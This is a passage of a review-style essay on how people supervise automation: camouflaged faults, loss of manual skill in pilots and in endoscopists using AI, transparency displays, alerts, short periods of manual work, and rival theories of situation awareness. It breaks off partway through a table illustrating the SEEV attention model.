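Even an operator who watches closely can notice a fault late, because the automation has removed a cue to the fault or corrected for it. Bainbridge described this as "camouflage", and it has preceded several aviation accidents.

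Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that compared obvious failures with subtle ones. Gawron reviews several. In a 1965 study by Miller, people quickly noticed when a system began responding to their inputs too strongly or in the wrong direction, because either fault soon produced large errors. When Gai and Curry gave two pilots false instrument readings during automatic landings in 1977, the pilots detected larger errors sooner. Beringer tested 29 pilots in 1996 and recorded response times of 11.8 to 53.8 seconds when the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees a second, compared with 21.2 to 85.1 seconds when it changed the pitch at 0.2 degrees a second.

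Automation that keeps errors small will therefore probably turn the first kind of failure into the second. But these experimenters changed the failure itself and did not test whether automation was hiding it. The flights through simulated ice came closer to testing this, but did not establish whether the autopilot delayed detection. The size of any effect must also depend on which cue is missing, since people did just as well with a joystick that had no resistance.

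Checking more often helps little when automation masks a fault. Suppose an autopilot hides a fault for 30 minutes before anything shows on the display. An operator who checks the display every 10 minutes will notice the fault after 30 + 5 = 35 minutes on average. Checking every 5 minutes shortens that to 32.5 minutes, and even constant watching cannot bring it below 30. By then the automation may be close to its limit, and the operator may have very little time to identify a fault that has been growing for half an hour, without having seen how it began.

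## Loss of skill as a separate cause of failed takeovers

An operator who finds a fault with little time left has to rely on skill, which may have faded months earlier. Skill fades over weeks or months without practice, and only more practice restores it. Awareness can disappear in minutes, but it is also quicker to restore. For example, a pilot who spends five minutes on a radio problem may lose track of altitude, but a short look at the instruments will restore most of what they missed.

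A failed takeover can look the same whether the pilot has lost track of the situation or lost the skill to fly by hand. Suppose an autopilot disconnects and the aircraft wanders for 20 seconds before the pilot levels it. One pilot might spend 15 seconds working out what the aircraft is doing, then recover perfectly. Another might understand at once but overcorrect four times because they haven't flown by hand for months. Investigators can't easily tell which happened from a record of the altitude alone. A recording of the controls may not be enough either, because a pilot who does nothing for 15 seconds could be confused about the situation or trying to remember the procedure.

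### An experiment that would separate the two

To measure each cause, researchers would have to vary recent practice and current involvement independently. Half the pilots, chosen at random, would fly by hand every week for six months while the rest always used the autopilot. On the day of the test, the researchers would randomly assign pilots from both groups to fly by hand or monitor the autopilot for the hour before the failure. An alarm would signal the failure, to rule out poor vigilance as a cause of slow recovery. The recovery times in the table are invented.

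| Practice over six months | Flying by hand before the failure | Monitoring before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| By hand every week | 10 seconds | 14 seconds |
| None by hand | 13 seconds | 17 seconds |

Here monitoring adds 4 seconds whether or not the pilots have practised, and lack of practice adds 3 seconds in either role. Someone who compared only regular hand flyers with habitual monitors would find a 7-second gap and might attribute all of it to lost awareness. The two causes could also make each other worse. If the unpractised monitors took 25 seconds, monitoring would add 4 seconds for practised pilots and 12 for unpractised ones, so the share of the delay due to monitoring would have no single value.

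SAGAT questions in separate trials would show whether the monitors knew less. An hour of hand flying is also a warm-up, however, which would still complicate the comparison. The researchers could let everyone fly by hand briefly before the monitoring began, but this would also restore some of the skill whose loss they wanted to measure.

Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Most monitoring experiments test people soon after training, and most skill studies compare people with more and less practice while they work by hand.

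### Airline pilots without their automation

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 working airline pilots, who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation.

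In a Boeing 747-400 simulator, pilots followed programmed routes on autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make), and by hand using only the basic instruments. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 1 of 48 occasions with the autopilot and on 5 of 48 in each hand-flown condition. The difference was not statistically significant.

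Pilots had the most trouble with hand flying when they abandoned a landing and climbed away. They missed their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director, but on only 2 of 32 without it. The automatic throttle, which pilots used along with the flight director, is a more likely cause than the pace of the manoeuvre, which Casner and colleagues blame, because the pace was the same in both conditions. They also suspect that the throttle caused speed errors during the arrival.

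Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised on basic instruments alone. Recent practice did not predict how well pilots flew, but two pilots are far too few to show whether practising on basic instruments helps.

The thinking skills had held up less well. None of the pilots still practised navigating by radio beacons, the method they had learned before computers took over the job. Almost all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight's progress. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, or announced it in the wrong place, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

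Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them.

| | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator skewed | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

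Pilots nearly always noticed the failure but had more trouble with the later steps of the intervention. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots kept following them until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added power, and half the pilots set off the warning four or more times.

The experiment tested each pilot once, so it can't show how far anyone's skills had declined. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing instrument failures, and three said they had not received much training in it. The navigation exercise may also have been harder than the hand flying. The evidence for decay comes partly from the 1971 experiment, which tested people before and after a break. Casner and colleagues add that hand skills last only if pilots master them first, so the finding may not apply to people who learn a job with automation from the start,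 as many programmers now do.

### Attention as a form of practice

Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand on basic instruments. This mind wandering was not reliably related to errors in hand flying, but pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76).

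Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep rehearsing navigation if they follow the flight closely while the computer navigates, but not if they daydream. If so, lapses of attention that last minutes add up to a loss of skill over years. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this. With 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 could reflect a true one from about 0.1 to 0.8. The study also used prompts to measure mind wandering on just one day, in a simulator. A pilot who is inattentive by temperament might both daydream more and navigate worse, without either causing the other.

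### Recent practice and precision

Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) also examined the hand flying of airline pilots in *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*. Casner and colleagues cite the 2010 results as showing a similar "rustiness", with few errors serious enough to matter in operation.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found clearer signs of decline. They measured how far pilots strayed from the path of an instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide aircraft to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision significantly better than time since flight school or total hours flown. Lack of practice is the simplest explanation, although the groups may have differed in other ways because airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random.

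These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Casner and colleagues, because the two measures treat small errors differently. A deviation score includes every small error, while Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only if it exceeded 300 feet. A pilot whose typical error grows from 50 feet to 100 has become less precise but would still be within that limit. The loss of precision hardly matters on a calm approach, but it might matter after an autopilot has disconnected close to the ground.

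### Endoscopists working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those they did without AI in the three months after.

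The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used AI, the rate was 25.3%.

A doctor working without AI is in active control throughout, so passive monitoring during the examination can't explain the drop. Forgetting is not an obvious explanation either, because the doctors still worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 examinations counted after it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. That would make them look less carefully, which is closer to complacency than to losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. They cite an experiment by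 Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping. If that habit persists when the AI is off, doctors could miss adenomas they are still able to identify.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, proposed that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

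AI may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre España, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors rushed or tired. But those figures cover only diagnostic examinations, which increased mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres had room for more of them. The doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A more serious concern is that the suspension also led the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

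Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, or how long the doctors had spent inspecting the bowel. The drop was also much larger among the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The result with AI switched on is also ambiguous. The detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced, but not significantly so. A change in the patients could have lowered the rate both with and without AI, or the doctors might have become worse at detection and AI made up only part of the loss. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

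### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

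| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did reliably worse after losing the AI than before having it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a drop in the odds of detection as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall of about 5 percentage points in the detection rate. The AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

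Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided work was tested, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian doctors also had time to regain any lost skill through practice during the final phase. Comparing their first few weeks without AI with later weeks would help show whether they did.

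Temporary harm can't explain the Japanese results, however, because doctors there also alternated between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had installed AI in half its examination units. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. In a later reply to critics, the Japanese team suggested that doctors may have learned from the AI, but three years of ordinary experience could have had the same effect. One observational study found a decline and two later ones found none, so it is doubtful that AI use generally makes endoscopists worse at working without it.

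### Losing awareness through lack of skill

In the laboratory, automation can slow takeovers even without skill decay. Users in Endsley and Kiris's navigation study had not spent months away from the task when the expert system failed, so their delay in taking over must have come from something else, such as poorer understanding or the need to switch tasks. Operators at work have often used the same automation for years, so lost skill could account for some of their slow takeovers.

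Measuring awareness would help, but a low score would not show that monitoring was the cause. Casner and colleagues' pilots were navigating for themselves when they lost track of where they were on the approach. People need skill to build awareness, since they have to know what to check, when to check it and how to combine what they find. Manual practice can also make people better monitors, as Kessel and Wickens found with their tracking task. Lost awareness may well have been the immediate cause of the pilots' errors, but being in control was not enough to prevent it.

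## Designs meant to keep or restore awareness

Only practice restores lost skill, but designers can address the other causes of poor takeovers by changing the automation or its displays. A display of what the automation is doing can reveal a fault that would otherwise stay hidden. Alerts draw the attention of an operator who has stopped checking. Operators who still make some of the decisions process the situation less passively, and short periods of manual work make them look for faults again. It is unclear how far the extra information from displays and alerts can make up for a lack of involvement in decisions and manual work.

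### Seeing into the automation

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes two nearly opposite meanings of "transparency." People who build remote-controlled robots may call a system transparent if its operator can forget it is there. In research on supervision, a transparent system shows the operator what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

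Many experimenters use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014 and which has three levels modelled on Endsley's. Suppose software turns Flight A to keep it away from Flight B. At Level 1, the display shows that the software is turning A. Level 2 adds the reason, which is that B is climbing to A's altitude on a crossing route. Level 3 adds how far apart the flights should pass and how uncertain that forecast is. All three levels are based on the traffic the software has detected, so a controller could understand the display perfectly and still miss an aircraft that the software had failed to detect.

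Designers can also disclose the levels in a different order. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes a concept for supervising autonomous ships. The first layer shows the system's decision, which is the ship's planned track over its next three steps of six minutes each. The next layer highlights the vessels that the system treats as risks, and the last adds everything its sensors have detected. The designers reasoned that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. They had not yet tested the concept on supervisors.

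### One interface at three levels of disclosure

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested transparency with a task in which students choose one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others can discover it, and lower scores are better. The weight of each score varies between missions, and conditions along a vehicle's route can change its scores.

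Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision, and vehicle 1 scores 30 on it while vehicle 2 scores 35. Traffic on vehicle 1's route adds 10, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. The system overlooks the traffic and recommends vehicle 1. In Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a student would have had one of three displays:

| Added information | What the display adds to the map and the weights | How the error appears |
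|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The student has to work out that 30 + 10 is more than 35 |
| Medium | Bars with the system's final scores | Vehicle 1's bar reads 30 instead of 40 |
| High | Also each condition the system counted and the amount it added or subtracted | The traffic symbol and the "+10" are missing above the bar |

The 142 students each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The system recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time. When they had recommendations, students with medium or high information chose correctly on 91% of missions, reliably more often than students with none. Correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds with no added information, 19.9 with medium and 15.7 with high. The high-information display was probably faster to use than the medium one because a missing symbol is easier to spot than a wrong total.

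Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments in which students did this task or a close variant. Higher transparency made their decisions faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. Accuracy rose because they accepted more good advice. They did not reject bad advice more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the system.

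In one of those experiments, the system gave good advice on 80% of missions, and students accepted that advice 92% of the time with high transparency and 88% with low. Over 50 missions, this difference adds 1.6 correct choices among the 40 with good advice. It adds none among the ten with bad advice, which are the ones that resemble an automation failure.

The usual measure of how well people tell good advice from bad can hide this. It is

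*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of good advice that people accept, *F* is the share of bad advice that they accept, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If *H* rises from 0.88 to 0.92 and *F* stays the same, *d*′ rises by about 0.23, even though people are just as likely as before to follow the system into a mistake.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues hoped that students would study the extra information more carefully if they had asked for it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, they let them choose high or low transparency for each mission. Students chose high transparency on only 39% and 43% of missions, and about a fifth never chose it. Having the choice did not make them more accurate. In the first experiment, they chose high transparency more often on missions that looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them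 more money. A display that people have to request may therefore help little when a failure occurs during work that looks easy.

### Where transparency helps and where it doesn't

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experimental papers on transparency and sorted them by what the participants had to do.

| Participants' job | Papers | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
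| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with conflicting results | No change | Mostly better judgement of proposals; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged | Mostly better |
| Only monitor | 6 | Better or unchanged | Mixed | Hardly measured |

In some of the experiments with proposals, though not in the pooled Australian experiments, people also rejected more of the bad proposals. The evidence is most limited for people who only monitor, although they are the most likely to be out of the loop. Experimenters never asked them to take over, so these studies can't show whether transparency would have helped them do it.

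The awareness results also depend on the measure. An experiment on flying a helicopter alongside drones found an improvement with SAGAT but none with SART, perhaps because SART reflects people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that was more favourable overall. Transparency improved accuracy by a large amount, speed by a medium amount, and also raised awareness. It also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

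Most participants in van de Merwe and colleagues' review were students or other non-experts. The main exception is Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two of them, the displays showed what small automatic devices around the plant, such as controllers and protections, were doing. Crews with these displays responded faster when something went wrong and found the work less complex.

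In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures during a cold start, and separate displays showed its past and current actions. Crews with these displays detected fewer deviations in the plant than crews without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, the information would help more on the display that operators already use to monitor the plant.

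Two studies found no benefit from displaying how confident the automation is in its advice, which is meant to help people check the doubtful cases. Students in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, made better use of advice when they could see the reasoning behind it, but not when they could see a confidence rating. Pharmer and colleagues got the same result for confidence ratings in a simulated ship collision task. They had more success when they explained beforehand which factors the aid used. Students then followed its advice more often than in an earlier study, where students had followed it 71% of the time although it was right 87% of the time. But the newer aid also used the rules of navigation at sea, unlike the earlier one, and this may explain part of the increase.

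### Alerts

A transparent display helps only if the operator looks at it, whereas an alert can reach someone who is daydreaming or busy with another task. The best alerts also help the operator identify the failure, which is the next step of the intervention. In one of Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, crews rated their awareness higher when verbal messages told them which equipment had failed and why, but not when the messages reported only what had failed. The ratings came from SART, however, whose score also rises when a task feels less demanding, and these crews did find the work less demanding.

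Alerts can also respond to where the operator is looking. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes an air traffic control simulator that tracks the controller's eyes and highlights any aircraft that has flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it. An aircraft at 480 knots covers that distance in about 11 seconds. With a dozen aircraft at that speed, the controller would have to look at a different one about every second to prevent any highlighting. A busy controller could end up looking at aircraft just to clear highlights instead of thinking about the traffic, and a glance that cancels a highlight doesn't prove that the controller understood anything. The simulator uses this highlighting only after the controller's vigilance has dropped and it has returned some tasks to manual control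 in response, so a test of the whole system can't show what the highlighting contributes.

The main problem with alerts is false alarms, which are hard to avoid when failures are rare. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a failure, and an alarm catches every failure but also sounds by mistake on 1% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, it will sound for 100 real failures and 999 times by mistake, so only about 9% of the alarms will be genuine. An operator who responds slowly to such an alarm may be using their time sensibly. Responding to every alarm has a drawback too, since false alarms made the maritime trainees slower at solving the real faults.

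### Information or involvement

More information helps people who lack it, but the automation users in Endsley and Kiris's navigation study had the facts and fell behind in understanding them. An explanation of each recommendation might have helped, since a good explanation spells out what the facts mean. But if they fell behind because they were not making the decisions, an explanation would not have changed that, and people can accept an explanation as passively as they accept the advice.

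An experiment could test whether giving people the information is enough, or whether following automation passively weakens their understanding even when the information is on the screen. Some people would make the decisions while others followed the automation, and half of each group would have a transparent display. The automation would then fail, an alarm would sound, and everyone would take over. If information is enough, people who had followed transparent automation should understand the situation as well as those who had made the decisions, and recover as quickly. If passive processing is the problem, they should do equally well on Level 1 questions but worse on Level 2 questions, and take longer to decide.

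Gegoff and colleagues came closest to this design, since they varied both the information and whether students received a recommendation. They expected the information to help most when students had to decide unaided. Students correctly judged the accuracy of the displayed information on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference is in the direction that passive processing predicts, but it is tiny.

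The students were also less accurate and slower when they made the whole decision themselves. They chose the right vehicle on 85% of missions without recommendations and 89% with them, and their correct decisions took 17.4 seconds without recommendations and 16.1 seconds with them. The added information reliably improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. However, the difference between its effects with and without a recommendation was well within chance (*p* = 0.28), so the result does not establish that information needs a recommendation to be useful.

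The experiment was not a strong test of passive processing. Students had to judge the accuracy of the information after every mission, which gave them a reason to check it even when they had a recommendation. They also chose a vehicle every time and never had to take over from a failed system. Nobody measured their situation awareness.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) did test takeovers in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people who had been working with less automation resolved it faster than those who had been working with more. This agrees with the earlier findings in favour of intermediate levels of automation, but here too the faster group may have been faster only because it had more practice.

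### Short periods of manual work

Designers can also keep a high level of automation for most of a shift and hand the task back to the operator at intervals. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with the simplified flight task used to study complacency. Participants did three 30-minute sessions with the engine task automated. In the middle of the second session, one group took it over for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. For the remaining participants, it stayed automated throughout.

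All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then spent ten minutes finding malfunctions by hand detected significantly more failures afterward than before. The manual work may have reminded people how often malfunctions occur and what they look like, much as an obvious mistake by an AI system can prompt its users to start checking again. It may also have just broken the monotony. Adding a group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task would help separate these explanations.

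Manual periods take attention away from other work, such as the gauge monitoring in Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment. Every handover can also lead to errors, so a manual period in heavy traffic or bad weather could cause the trouble it was meant to prevent. Manual periods are safer in quiet conditions, but the operator then practises only the easy version of the task.

The manual work also has to exercise the skills that a takeover would require. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation than with the controls, so ten minutes of hand flying along a route worked out by the computer would do little for them. They would have to do the navigation themselves as well.

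## Rival theories of situation awareness

Designers who want to keep operators aware need to know whether operators must remember information or only be able to find it quickly. Suppose an experimenter asks the controller responsible for Flights A and B for B's altitude. The controller can't remember it, but knows it is on the second line of B's label and could read it in a second. SAGAT, which blanks the displays, would score this as a lack of Level 1 awareness. Endsley's rivals would judge the controller differently because they disagree about what SA is and where it is located. They also give different reasons why someone supervising automation might lose it.

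### Awareness as a cycle

In 1976 the psychologist Ulric Neisser described perception as a cycle. People's knowledge directs where they look and what they do, which determines what information they pick up, and that information changes their knowledge. Marilyn Adams, Yvette Tenney and Richard Pew applied this to SA in *Situation Awareness and the Cognitive Management of Complex Systems* (1995). For them, SA is both the knowledge a person has at a given moment and the state of the cycle that keeps it up to date. This account and Endsley's are more similar than their diagrams suggest, because Endsley's theory also lets expectations guide attention.

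The cycle depends on which knowledge is active. In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Adams and Pew (1990) borrowed a description of memory from research on reading. Explicit focus holds the few things a person is thinking about, and implicit focus holds the rest of the current situation. Earlier events and general knowledge are inactive, and take effort or a strong cue to retrieve. A pilot following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway, will notice at once if its indicator moves, and will quickly make sense of a change in engine noise because it belongs to the same landing. An unrelated radio call just before touchdown is much harder to take in.

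On this account, a controller who has forgotten B's altitude but is thinking about the crossing routes will realize as soon as they read the label that B is about to reach A's altitude. A controller whose mind is on another part of the sector could read the label just as fast but take longer to see why the altitude matters. Both would fail the SAGAT question about altitude, and both might answer a SPAM probe about it quickly. A question about the coming conflict would better distinguish the two. Adams and Pew use "situational awareness" only for a person's active knowledge, so for them the altitude is not part of the controller's awareness until the controller reads it.

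The cycle can also keep a mistake going. Adams and Pew describe a crash at Detroit in which air traffic control interrupted the crew's checklist before they had verified the flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. The crew took off without lowering them. They had received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and when the aircraft performed poorly, they responded as though windshear were the cause.

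Automation weakens the cycle by taking away most of the operator's actions. A supervisor still chooses where to look, but makes fewer inputs whose results might contradict an expectation. To test a suspicion by hand, as some pilots in the icing experiment did, the supervisor has to switch the automation off. Adams and Pew add that acquiring awareness takes work. Pilots in computerised cockpits no longer had to scan hundreds of gauges, but had to oversee the computers instead, which takes discipline because little happens to prompt it.

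### Awareness defined by goals

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock also start from Neisser's cycle, but define SA as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness". They set out the theory in the 1994 proceedings edited by Gilson and colleagues and in a journal article a year later. They see SA as the capacity that makes the cycle produce competent behaviour, whatever situation arises. Because they place SA in the relationship between a person and a task, a record of what the person knows at one moment cannot capture it.

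Smith and Hancock cite controllers' reports of "losing the picture". Experienced controllers often realise that their picture of the traffic is breaking down while it is still happening, so Smith and Hancock argue that SA must include the process that builds and checks the picture, as well as the picture's contents. But people don't always notice the loss. The pilots whose minds wandered in Casner and Schooler's simulator reported it when asked, but they might not have noticed it unprompted.

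Smith and Hancock also insist that SA be judged by a standard from outside the person. If operators could set their own goals on the spot, their awareness would always be perfect, because whatever they noticed would count as what they needed to notice. For a controller, the standard is keeping aircraft safely apart. Smith and Hancock represent it with a "risk-space", a graph whose axes include the distance between two aircraft and their relative speed. Thresholds divide the graph into regions where the flights can proceed, where the controller must act, and where the pilots must take evasive action.

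Flights A and B are 60 miles apart and closing at 600 knots, so they will meet in six minutes unless someone intervenes. Another pair, the same distance apart but closing at 60 knots, would meet in an hour. The two pairs occupy different points on the graph and may call for different actions. The graph applies to any sector. Smith and Hancock offer it as an observer's description of what a competent controller can do, and don't claim that controllers have such a graph in their heads.

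By this standard, forgetting B's altitude is harmless if the controller reads it in time to prevent the conflict. The theory is less helpful with passive monitoring. Smith and Hancock require a person with SA to be seeking information and taking action, not merely conscious of the environment and attending to it. Someone who only watches automation therefore lacks SA almost by definition, so an experiment can't use this definition to test whether passive monitoring reduces awareness. The definition is also hard to reconcile with Ephrath and Curry's finding that pilots detected failures sooner on the axis they were only monitoring, unless searching for faults counts as action.

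In *Theory of Activity and Situation Awareness* (1999), Gregory Bedny and David Meister draw on activity theory, a school of Soviet psychology that studies behaviour as the pursuit of goals. They divide an activity into orientation, execution and evaluation. During orientation, a person forms a picture of the situation and the goal, and during evaluation, they compare the result with the goal. SA belongs mainly to orientation, and Bedny and Meister describe it as a person's conscious, dynamic reflection on the situation. How the person understands the goal, and how much it matters to them, affects which facts they treat as relevant.

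For Bedny and Meister, it matters why the controller doesn't know B's altitude. A controller who knows that the routes cross but has put off checking the figure has a sound orientation, unlike one who thinks B's altitude is irrelevant, even if both could find it equally fast. A supervisor might fall out of the loop because, while the machine is pursuing the goal, they have no results of their own to evaluate and little reason to revise their picture of the situation. That fits the finding that pilots' minds wandered less when they were responsible for flying, even though the automation was doing the same work. But the parts of the theory all influence one another, so unless each part is measured, the theory could accommodate almost any result.

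### Looking things up instead of remembering them

Situated theories come closest to implying that the controller has lost nothing. Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015), in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*, distinguish SA in which operators store the information themselves from SA in which they leave it in the world but remember where it is and can get it quickly. The controller has the second type of awareness of B's altitude. CHAAT's *A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, a summary from the research centre that developed the theory, describes operators as storing a general layout of what is where instead of a detailed picture, and presents the approach as an addition to Endsley's model. Situated theories still place the knowledge of where to look in a person's head, whereas theories of distributed SA treat awareness as a property of the whole system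 of people and tools.

Some information is better left on the display than memorized. B is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute, so an altitude read a minute ago is now wrong by 1,000 feet, and the controller does better to remember where to find the current one. B's clearance to climb to A's altitude changes much less often and is worth remembering, because it is the reason to check B's altitude.

In *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks* (1995), Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and Jeff Pelz tested how much people store in memory. Participants copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen while the experimenters tracked their eyes. They often looked at the pattern to get a block's colour, picked up a matching block, and looked again to see where it went, even though they could easily have remembered the colour and position together. When the pattern was farther away, they looked back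 less often and relied more on memory.

People therefore leave information in the world when it is easy to look up. But the pattern stayed still, and the task prompted each look, because people could not place a block without knowing where it went. A controller issuing a clearance has a similar prompt to check B's altitude, but loses it if software issues the clearances. The controller may then never look at the altitude, despite knowing exactly where to find it. Situated theory can thus explain how a supervisor falls out of the loop. The supervisor may also gradually forget where things are, or an update may move them.

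The same weakness appears in the pilots' reports that Jones and Endsley classified, where the most common error was failing to check available data. In a commentary in the 1995 proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, Billings lists two separate gaps in operators' training: not knowing where to find information and not knowing when it is needed. SPAM tests whether controllers know where to find information but not whether they know when they need it, because each question prompts them to look for particular information. A controller could answer every probe quickly and still not have thought to check B before the conflict.

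Endsley compared situated SA with the three-level model in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*. In earlier work, Endsley had used experiments to answer the complaint that SAGAT only tests memory. In one of the 1995 studies, fighter pilots answered questions at different times after a simulated air battle froze. Their accuracy did not decline over five or six minutes, far longer than people can hold an unrehearsed list of numbers in working memory. Endsley's explanation is that experienced operators can also draw on long-term memory.

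The result is good evidence that a few minutes of questioning don't erase what pilots know, but it can't show that they had stored everything they needed. If a pilot had relied on the display for an altitude instead of memorizing it, the answer would be wrong in the first second and no worse five minutes later, so the absence of a decline is consistent with both theories.

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared studies using SAGAT with studies using SPAM and favoured SAGAT. Endsley devised SAGAT, but *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies, reached a similar view. It found that SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity among techniques that question operators, though it also had some usability problems. These findings support using SAGAT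 to measure what people can recall, but they do not settle whether awareness should also include what people can look up.

### Predicting where people look

Wickens's models of attention start from the look itself. The best known, SEEV, takes its name from four influences on where people look next: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In a simple form, the attraction of each part of a display is

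*sS* − *efEF* + *exEX* + *vV*

*S* is salience, or how much a location stands out, and *EF* is the effort of looking there. *EX* is expectancy, or how often the person expects new information there, and *V* is the value of that information to the task. The lower-case letters are weights. An ideal observer would follow only expectancy and value, so salience and effort help explain why real people look in the wrong place.

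Suppose a controller divides attention between a traffic display and a weather display. The ratings below are invented, all the weights are 1, and each display's share of attention is its score divided by the total.

| | *S* | *EF* | *EX* | *V* | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, controller separates the flights | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 75% |
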